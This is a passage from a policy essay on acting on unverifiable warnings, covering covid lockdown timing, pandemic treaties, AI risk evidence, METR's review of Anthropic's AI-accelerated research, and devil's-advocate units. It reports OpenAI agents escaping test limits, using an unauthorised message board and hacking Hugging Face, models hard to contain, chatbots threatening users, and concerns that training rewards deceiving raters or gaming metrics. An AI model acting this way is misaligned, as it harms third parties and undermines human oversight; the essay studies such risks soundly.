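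The argument over masks was similar. Trials of masks against flu had been inconclusive, and WHO didn't recommend masks for the general public until June 2020. Officials who wanted a good trial first would have had to wait a long time. In a large trial in Bangladesh, villages where researchers gave out surgical masks and encouraged people to wear them had about 11% fewer confirmed symptomatic infections. But a 2023 review of all the trials was still inconclusive about how much masks help. Governments had meanwhile closed schools, a far more disruptive measure, without any trial.

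Hospitals were running out of masks, which gave officials one good reason to hesitate before telling everyone to wear them. The Independent Panel reports that by March 2020 the world could make only about 60% of the protective equipment it needed. Telling everyone to wear a mask is much less likely to leave hospitals short in a country with 1.7 billion masks than in one with 117 million.

The panel thinks that in the first days of an outbreak of a new respiratory virus, governments should assume that people can infect each other unless the evidence shows otherwise. This assumption will often be wrong, as it would have been for bird flu in Vietnam. The mistake is tolerable if it leads to gloves for nurses and checks on a few flights, but a government that closed its borders every time would soon have to stop.

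### The cost of two weeks

In most of the earlier cases, waiting a few weeks for better evidence would have cost little. An epidemic is different, because each infected person infects others. If cases double every d days, then after t days they have multiplied by

2^(t/d).

If infections double every three days, they multiply by about 5 in a week and 25 in two weeks. A hundred infections become about 2,500 in two weeks and 65,000 in four. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites a Chinese model in which introducing measures five days earlier would have led to 40,991 cases by the end of April, and introducing them five days later would have led to 351,874. The ten-day difference increases cases almost ninefold, about what a three-day doubling time would produce.

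Delay also raises the threshold for acting. Early on, tracing contacts may be enough. Later, tracers can't keep up, so a government has to use measures that cost more (a higher C in the threshold formula) and prevent a smaller share of the harm (a lower e). The chance of harm needed to justify acting therefore rises with every week of waiting. A government could then go from thinking it is too early to act to thinking it is too late, without acting ever seeming worthwhile in between.

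Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated the harm caused by England's delay. The government advised people to keep their distance from 17 March and enforced a lockdown from 24 March. Using confirmed cases, mostly from hospitals, they estimated that infections grew by about 21% a day at first and 6% a day after the advice took effect, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. They then simulated the epidemic 100,000 times with both measures introduced one or two weeks earlier.

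In the model, acting a week earlier reduced cases by 74% and deaths up to 1 June by about 34,000, out of a total of 46,000. It also cut the time needed in lockdown from 69 days to 35. Acting two weeks earlier reduced cases by 93%.

Most of this follows from the growth rate. At 21% a day, cases multiply by 1.21⁷, or 3.8, in a week, so removing one week of growth leaves 1/3.8 of them, a reduction of 74%. The simulation adds a range of uncertainty, but its result depends on the doubtful assumption that the same measures would have had the same effect a week earlier. By mid-March, people had seen pictures of Italian hospitals, and many were staying at home before anyone told them to. People might have cooperated less with earlier orders, and some of the slowdown would have happened without any orders. Arnold and colleagues also assumed that the same share of people with confirmed cases would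 have died, and they warn that the figure for all deaths is less certain than the one for hospital deaths because the virus spread separately in care homes.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives a lower figure, saying that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. Part of the difference is that its model brought forward the lockdown but not the advice that preceded it. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports an objection from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, long-standing critics of lockdowns, that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as fact. They are right that nobody can observe what would have happened with an earlier lockdown, and "approximately 23,000" sounds more exact than it is. But their objection is to the size of the estimate. An earlier lockdown would have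 saved hardly anyone only if the lockdown itself did very little or people would have ignored an earlier one.

Some British advisers feared that if restrictions began too early, people would tire of them and abandon them just when they mattered most. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* says that it can sometimes be worthwhile to hold a measure in reserve while learning more about a disease, but that an epidemic growing as fast as covid leaves effectively no time to do so. Hallett, who doesn't recommend lockdowns, thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the milder measures of 16 March had come sooner.

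### What governments have built since

On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing pandemics and sharing the means to fight them. The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reports that the treaty can't take effect until countries agree on an annex about how they will share dangerous viruses and bacteria, and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Poorer countries don't want to hand over samples and then wait for vaccines behind richer countries, as many did in 2021.

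Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. In September they were still discussing which diseases the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). That month, one of the treaty's architects warned about further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador spoke of considerable progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After that, 60 countries will still have to ratify the treaty.

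Changes to the International Health Regulations have gone faster. Since September 2025, WHO has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than the one it issued on 30 January 2020. This answers the complaint that the old rules never mentioned pandemics. But most governments did little in response to the 2020 alert, and a higher one will help only if they decide beforehand what they will do when WHO declares it. The United States rejected the changes, and it left WHO in January 2026.

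Funding has been harder to keep. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding to prepare. The World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund the same year, but by 2025 it had raised far less than $10.5 billion in total. In 2025, WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, and the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been ready first against covid. Britain held its largest pandemic exercise yet that autumn. But a White House office that Congress had created in 2022 to coordinate pandemic planning had hardly any staff by the middle of 2025, about five years after covid began. California's cuts came about as long after it bought its mobile hospitals.

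## Whether evidence about advanced AI will come in time

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive in time to use it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, and the treaty still worked. With covid, a delay of two weeks was disastrous. For advanced AI, nobody knows how long the lead time is, or even whether the hazard exists.

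Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build AI models by training them on huge amounts of data. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, so they can't fully predict it. Some researchers warn that systems much more capable than people could pursue aims that nobody intended, resist being corrected or switched off, and at worst kill everybody. There are also warnings that AI could help people make weapons or could discriminate against job applicants. The warning about losing control is the hardest to check, because it mainly concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

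### The evidence dilemma

Governments that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned a regular review of the science on advanced AI. More than a hundred experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work or aren't needed, but if it waits for firm evidence, it may have no good options left when that evidence arrives.

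Officials faced much the same choice over ozone, but the chemistry of the stratosphere did not change while scientists studied it. A survey of the dam's foundations would also be useful for years, whereas a study of an AI model can be out of date within months. The research organisation METR published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and one for the next version twelve weeks later.

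### How demands for evidence can delay it

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that waits for evidence may also get less of it. One reason is that companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes turned hostile and threatened users. Microsoft patched the chatbot but never published a report on the technical and management choices behind the problem, so other developers couldn't learn from the incident.

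Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A developer can train a model not to insult a particular group of people, and anyone can check the result. The same model may still show subtler prejudice in its choice of words. A regulator who acts only on what researchers have measured will deal with the insults and miss the rest. Companies also do much of the measuring. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. (They have nothing like the control over research that the lead industry once had.)

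Casper and colleagues present three similar pleas for more evidence, from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who gains from delay, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone who doubted the swine flu programme in 1976 could have made the same plea and been right.

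They propose a more modest remedy than the comparison with tobacco suggests. They distinguish rules that limit what a company may build from process rules, which make it document its work, report problems and let others check. Because process rules produce evidence, a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them quickly, even if it may also be a reason to hesitate over limits. They list 15 goals for process rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do much more to meet them.

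### Disclosure first in California

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that those members of Congress had opposed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties. Newsom said policy should rest on "empirical evidence and science", and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead.

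*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that policy can draw on modelling, simulation, the history of other technologies and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, as well as on observed harm. Since companies publish little about important aspects of their models, the report recommends starting with disclosure. Companies would publish information about their safety practices and testing, outsiders would evaluate the models, and the law would protect employees who report problems. There would also be a system for collecting reports of harm from models in use, like the ones drug regulators have for side effects.

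This is close to what Casper and colleagues want, which is surprising because they criticised a 2024 article whose lead author was Bommasani. That article argued that highly committal policies need strong evidence. Casper and colleagues complained that it was vague and that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies. But neither side thinks a government needs proof of danger before it asks a company what it knows. In September 2025, Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

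Disclosure is a cheap first step that a government can easily reverse. It gives officials information but doesn't by itself make any system safer, and the information is useful only if they have time to read it and act on it. Disclosure also depends on companies describing their work frankly, and some of the events of 2026 give reason to doubt that they will.

### The sceptical case

The strongest objection to acting on the warning is that its probabilities are guesses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue this in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Astronomers can count craters to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike, but there is no record of civilisations that built very capable AI, and no accepted theory of what such systems would do. On this view, an estimate of 10% expresses how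 worried somebody is, and governments shouldn't use it to justify restricting people.

The estimates do vary widely, as this criticism implies. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate among AI specialists was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among participants with excellent records at forecasting other events, it was 0.38%. Months of argument, with prizes for persuading people, barely changed either figure.

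How much this matters depends on the policy. One that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth would save an expected 24 million of the eight billion people alive on the specialists' figure, and 3 million on the forecasters'. A rule that companies must report serious incidents would be justified on either figure, even if it were a hundred times less effective. A worldwide halt to AI development is harder to justify, because it could delay new medicines for years, and the estimate of how much danger it would remove is as much of a guess as the estimate of the danger itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against policies with large downsides, such as a halt, but weak against those with small ones, such as incident reporting.

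Another objection is that warnings about advanced AI benefit the companies that help to spread them. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) also draws a comparison with tobacco, but reaches a very different conclusion from Casper and colleagues. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about a future harm, whereas cigarette makers asked for more research into a present one. On this account, talking about a future harm makes discrimination and faked videos look minor and suggests that only the companies building such powerful systems can control them. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most capable models, but none of the executives who signed the call kept to it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had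 signed, and praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI law.

The sequence fits the theory, but it would also fit if executives believed the warning and disliked regulation anyway. Kayser-Bril offers no direct evidence of a plan. Some prominent people who warn about AI also have little to gain from AI sales, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the dangers. It is sensible to give a company's own warnings and reassurances little weight as evidence and to look for independent support.

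There is still a risk of capture by AI companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, complained in a letter to the minister for AI (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) that the head of a British public research funder had taken a senior lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both jobs. Officials who rely on such people for advice may hear more about the hazards that worry one company than about other hazards.

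### Solving only the problems that leaders understand

Research on AI safety might itself shorten the lead time. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for decades, bases an argument for this on the distinction between legible and illegible problems:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful system while a problem they understand remains unsolved.
2. Solving that problem therefore brings deployment forward.
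3. The problems they don't understand won't hold deployment back, so researchers will have less time to solve them.

Suppose a company needs six years to solve the problems it understands and ten to solve another that it doesn't understand. If it deploys its AI system after six years, the system will run for four years with that problem unsolved. If researchers solve the familiar problems in four years instead, the system will run for six years with the other problem unsolved. If they persuade the company that the other problem is real, it will wait the full ten years before deploying. Dai concludes that work on well-understood problems may do no good or even cause harm, and that making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it.

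Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be an example. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. It solved an obvious problem, that earlier models were often rude or useless, and so helped turn language models into products. Some researchers fear that it also teaches models to please their raters, which could make deception harder to detect.

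The most common objection is to the first step, the claim that solving familiar problems brings deployment forward. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The problem was easy to understand, yet about a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. If companies deploy regardless of such problems, solving them just makes the product safer.

Dai also considers the reply that researchers may need to practise on today's problems before they can solve the obscure ones, as engineers learn about large dams by building small ones. This reply is associated with Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback. Other critics say that if years of effort produce no clear account of how a problem would lead to disaster, the problem probably won't cause one. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it would have failed with ozone, because for eleven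 years nobody described the most important reactions, which took place on cloud particles.

Critics also asked for examples, and Dai published a list. Many of the items are philosophical, such as whether AI advisers would reason well about ethics. A minister would struggle to say what solving that problem would look like, which illustrates Dai's point but also makes it hard to act on. The argument is probably right about cautious companies and wrong about reckless ones. Because both kinds exist, it doesn't show that work on familiar problems is harmful in general.

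### Whether AI warners have cried wolf

People often say that several warnings about AI have already proved to be false alarms. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

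OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 itself was probably a false alarm. It did little harm, delaying researchers by nine months, and OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The broader concern about misuse was sound, as OpenAI has since banned accounts that used its later models in covert propaganda campaigns. Nobody at OpenAI had claimed that GPT-2 might end civilisation, so the episode is little evidence about warnings that some future system could.

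The 2023 letter that Musk signed is harder to classify. It asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Companies have since trained many such systems without a catastrophe, but the letter didn't predict when one would happen or that the next model would cause it. That year, Hinton predicted that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast a failure before 2043.

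Proposals for regulation come closer to being false alarms. In 2023, The Future Society, a research group, proposed strict rules for a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity's existence if their aims differed greatly from their makers'. The class covered models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. Meta had already let the public download a model above that threshold, and it caused no disaster. The group proposed the rules as a precaution and did not predict a disaster, but a reader could easily conclude that it had misjudged which models were dangerous.

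Clear, dated predictions of AI catastrophe that have failed are hard to find. This is weak evidence that the people giving warnings are reliable, because someone who never gives a date can't raise a false alarm or build up a track record. If someone says that AI might become uncontrollable at any time, a year in which that doesn't happen is never strong evidence against the claim.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

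Part of the warning is that if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to study it. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI improves AI with little human help, recursive self-improvement.

METR, a California non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 investigating how far this had gone at Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its staff had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures, and researchers who could explain them. They had no access to the unreleased models themselves and didn't ask to try them. They also interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

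Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, a composite score from many tests, rose 1.9 times as fast. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests were, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and subjectively estimated that help from AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff thought the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. That is compatible with overall progress doubling in speed, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the computers to run it.

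The range matters a great deal for lead time. A dangerous ability that was four years away at the old pace would be two years away at twice that pace, more than three and a half years away at 1.1 times, and less than a year and a half away at 2.9 times. These figures assume that the pace stays constant from now on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects it to keep rising, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers, and choosing which experiment to run next doesn't have one. Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong.

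Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Withholding them serves the company's commercial interest, but there is also a real safety argument for it, since a rival that copied the methods would shorten the lead time further.

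The case for some independent access is still strong. In the public version of a risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but someone who read only that could have imagined a much smaller number.

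METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised it for relying on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

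### Acting on expected progress

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected, and the company said it was relying on its expectations of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

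A trigger of this kind addresses the problem of lead time because nobody has to wait for the event. The reasoning resembles that of the Ethyl ruling, but the EPA had to defend its assessment in court, whereas here the company that decides whether the trigger has been met also bears the consequences. A share-sale document is also an odd place for a warning because investors like fast progress, although a company can face lawsuits for misleading statements in one.

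Later in November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

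These employees fit Clarke and Eddy's description of a good warner, since they are experts who work with the data. But it is nearly impossible for anyone else to check their claims. If the report is right, it somewhat supports Dai's first step, because the companies are hesitating over a problem they can see. But a model kept inside the company can still help build the next one, so holding back its release may not gain much time.

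On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, and it needs a measure of ability that everybody accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

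(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it gives each correct word a one in ten chance, and 5 if it gives each a one in five chance, so lower is better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies to use more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thought companies could easily game the measure, for instance by making a model worse at predicting ordinary text while leaving its other skills alone.

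A rule tied to the ozone estimates of the early 1980s would have failed for a similar reason. Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor, and may prefer a measure that suits the company. But the objection about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on trusting him, because other researchers can test whether ability rises while perplexity stays the same.

### What outsiders can check

The warning about losing control combines several claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

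| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| AI models are improving quickly | The abilities of released models | The abilities of models still inside companies |
| AI is speeding up AI research | Public test scores and METR's published estimates | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| AI systems sometimes break out of their limits | Incidents that affect other organisations | Incidents that a company keeps to itself |
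| Safeguards will fail with far more capable systems | Experiments on today's models | How well the results carry over |
| Such a failure would be catastrophic | The reasoning | The outcome, until it happens |

Even the first claim is becoming harder to check. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it had too few difficult tasks to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. For the next version, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests, and had ten working days to run a few evaluations of its own. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines the danger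 that models might act against their makers' wishes, is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

The third claim is now an observation rather than a prediction. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a letter, Onwurah asks the British government what reporting rules apply to such incidents and whether those rules are adequate. The break-in shows that current systems can get past real barriers, but not that they have lasting aims of their own or that people would be unable to regain control.

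The fourth claim is the crux, and not even the companies can check it directly without building the system that the warning is about. Experiments on today's models show how those models behave, but a more capable model might notice that it was being tested. Evidence from weaker systems may still be good enough to act on, as laboratory chemistry was for CFCs.

Members of Parliament are trying to obtain the evidence that does exist. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial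 secrecy might justify withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave Anthropic until 11 December to hand it over.

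## Procedures for warnings that cannot yet be checked

A parliamentary committee can press one company for one document, but most institutions receive warnings every week that nobody can check yet, and the people who receive them have other work to do. Clarke and Eddy's proposed American warning office would search for neglected hazards, but a water authority could start by keeping track of the warnings it already gets.

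### A duty to reply

Under a duty to reply, someone logs each warning and the institution must answer it in writing by a set date, though it doesn't have to agree. The best evidence on such duties comes from coroners, who investigate unexpected deaths. Their recommendations follow a death, so they aren't early warnings in the usual sense.

Since November 2009, most public bodies in the Australian state of Victoria have had to answer a coroner's recommendation within three months, and the court publishes the answers online. Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety*, asked the recipients of 164 recommendations what they had done. The recipients said they had carried out 37% in response to the coroner, had already taken the recommended step for 36%, and had rejected 27%. For about half of the recommendations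 they accepted, they said it mattered that they had to reply and that the public could read the reply.

A 2008 survey, done before the duty existed, had already found that Victorian organisations accepted 39% of recommendations. The earlier figure includes partial acceptance, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the duty made replies more reliable without making organisations much more willing to act.

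Organisations can also reply without addressing the warning. One study of 210 replies to coroners in England and Wales, summarised in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, found generic letters, references to existing policies that wouldn't have prevented the death, and attempts to blame somebody else. Others don't reply at all. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* found responses to 51% of the reports coroners sent to health service bodies and 19% of those sent to professional bodies. The judiciary now names organisations that miss the deadline, but it removes a name once a response arrives, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. An organisation can therefore get off the list with a late reply that doesn't address the coroner's concerns.

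Under American law, the secretary of transportation has 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board whether the department will adopt a recommendation, and must give a timetable or explain the refusal, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reports that agencies eventually adopt most of the board's aviation recommendations, but that hundreds stay open for years.

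The dam's director could make empty replies harder to write by requiring the authority to state on the form which step of the engineer's argument it doubts and what evidence would change its mind. People who gain from alarm can also abuse the duty to reply. A firm that repairs dams could send two hundred warnings and keep the staff busy for months, so the authority should have to answer each argument only once, however many letters repeat it.

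### Paying for the test that matters

A test is worth paying for only if one of its possible results would change the decision. Another inspection of the dam's dry face has no value if the director would keep the reservoir full whatever the inspectors found. Boreholes might settle whether the model is right. If a small budget is set aside for such tests, the director can order the boreholes without first having to persuade anyone that the dam is dangerous.

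Without direction, researchers often study well-known hazards rather than possible hazards that lack data. In *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, Grandjean looked at articles in 78 environmental journals between 2000 and 2009. Thirteen widely used chemicals that the EPA considered a high priority, because it lacked basic data on their hazards and on people's exposure, had 352 mentions in total, compared with 8,926 for lead. Five of the thirteen never appeared, and the EPA's publication of its list in 2006 made no visible difference by 2011. Grandjean partly blames the scientific tradition of repeating studies until a conclusion is solid, which keeps attention on hazards that everyone already recognizes.

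A company that benefits when no one acts on a warning can keep asking for one more test, or pay for a study too small to detect a hazard and then announce that it found none. Researchers who raise an alarm may want the grant to investigate it. An authority can resist both pressures more easily if it writes down beforehand which result would lead to which decision and how large a danger the test could miss, and then has someone other than the company or those researchers run the test.

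### Israel's devil's advocate

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Israeli intelligence had plenty of evidence that an attack was coming, but its leaders explained it away because they were convinced that Egypt wouldn't fight without better air cover. An official inquiry recommended a unit to argue against the prevailing view, and military intelligence set one up, known as the devil's-advocate unit.

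Fifty years later, Israel's leaders were just as convinced that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted quiet and couldn't mount a large attack. By then the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head still warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was drawing closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The warnings came in two papers for senior military and political decision-makers, dated 21 and 26 September 2023, and in two talks on 26 and 27 September. On 7 October, Hamas fighters crossed the border, killed more than a thousand people and took more than 200 hostages.

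Others had warned on different grounds. Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for a large invasion, which it called Jericho Wall, but senior officers regarded it as an aspiration. Sentries watching the border saw men with maps examining the fence, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. One officer told them the men were farmers. A sergeant in signals intelligence reported that Hamas forces had rehearsed the plan and could carry it out, and a lieutenant colonel answered, "It sounds imaginary to me." Israel Hayom's *IDF confirms Netanyahu got 4 strategic warnings prior to Oct. 7* (2024) adds that military intelligence sent the prime minister four warning letters between March and July.

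These warnings are easy to pick out now, and nobody has published a list of the same people's warnings that came to nothing. The unit's head also described the September papers in a letter written after the attack. But the unit had argued from diplomacy and the sentries from what they saw, so their warnings were largely independent and should have counted for more together. Testing the plan would also have taken little effort. Hanauer and Connell point out that analysts could have played through Jericho Wall as a war game to see whether it really was beyond Hamas.

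A unit whose job is to disagree will do so whether or not an attack is coming, so its disagreement alone is not evidence either way. Readers have to weigh the argument itself, and leaders who are sure of their view are the least likely to do that. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, which reviews a book by three Israeli specialists on the unit's history, reports that the unit was most effective when the head of intelligence trusted the person running it, and that constant challenge strained its relations with other analysts.

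A larger unit might not have helped. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of staff would have persuaded the generals, and CTC Sentinel (2024) attributes the surprise to several accumulated problems. No senior commander is known to have asked for an analysis that questioned the prevailing view until the early hours of 7 October. Even the army's first inquiries left out how it had handled the reports it had received since 2018 about Hamas's attack plans. A later panel took up that subject (The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*).

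### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments suggest that a devil's advocate helps, but less than somebody who really disagrees. A 1990 review cited by De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who heard none.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Participants decided how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that they thought came from other members of their group. Two members agreed with the participant on a low sum. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had assigned the role, using the same words in both cases. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study comparing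 the two kinds of dissent, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. In their own experiment, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with an assigned one, even when everybody knew that the assigned dissenter privately held the view they argued for.

The difference also appears among working people. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers were put into groups of three, only some of which agreed from the start. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. The two may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting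 money into a losing choice if their members had really disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

These exercises were short and the participants had no careers at stake, so the results probably understate how hard it is to dissent sincerely in an army. They still suggest that the director should find a specialist who believes the engineer and give that person time at the meeting, instead of asking a colleague to pretend. If nobody can be found, an AI program may be an adequate substitute. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites a study in which an AI devil's advocate improved some groups' predictions of risk. With either method, a leader who wants calm can hold the session, change nothing, and later cite it as proof that they listened. The minutes should therefore record which objection nobody could answer.

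### Protecting people who warn

If a mistaken warning harms the engineer as much as a correct one benefits them, the engineer will speak up only when the warning is more likely right than wrong. But the director needs to hear about a dam with a 0.3% chance of failing this year. In practice the incentive is even worse, because the engineer may get no credit for a warning that prevents a flood.

Protecting people who give warnings reduces the harm they face if they turn out to be wrong. An institution can forbid managers to punish honest warnings, let staff bypass their own boss, and remove the sender's name before a specialist reads the warning, which also keeps the specialist from judging it by the sender's rank. Before Hamas attacked Israel, a senior Israeli commander threatened a sentry with court-martial if she kept talking about what he called "nonsense". The general who headed the research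 division drafted an urgent letter to the prime minister but needed his superiors' permission to send it. He planned to do so after the holiday on which Hamas attacked.

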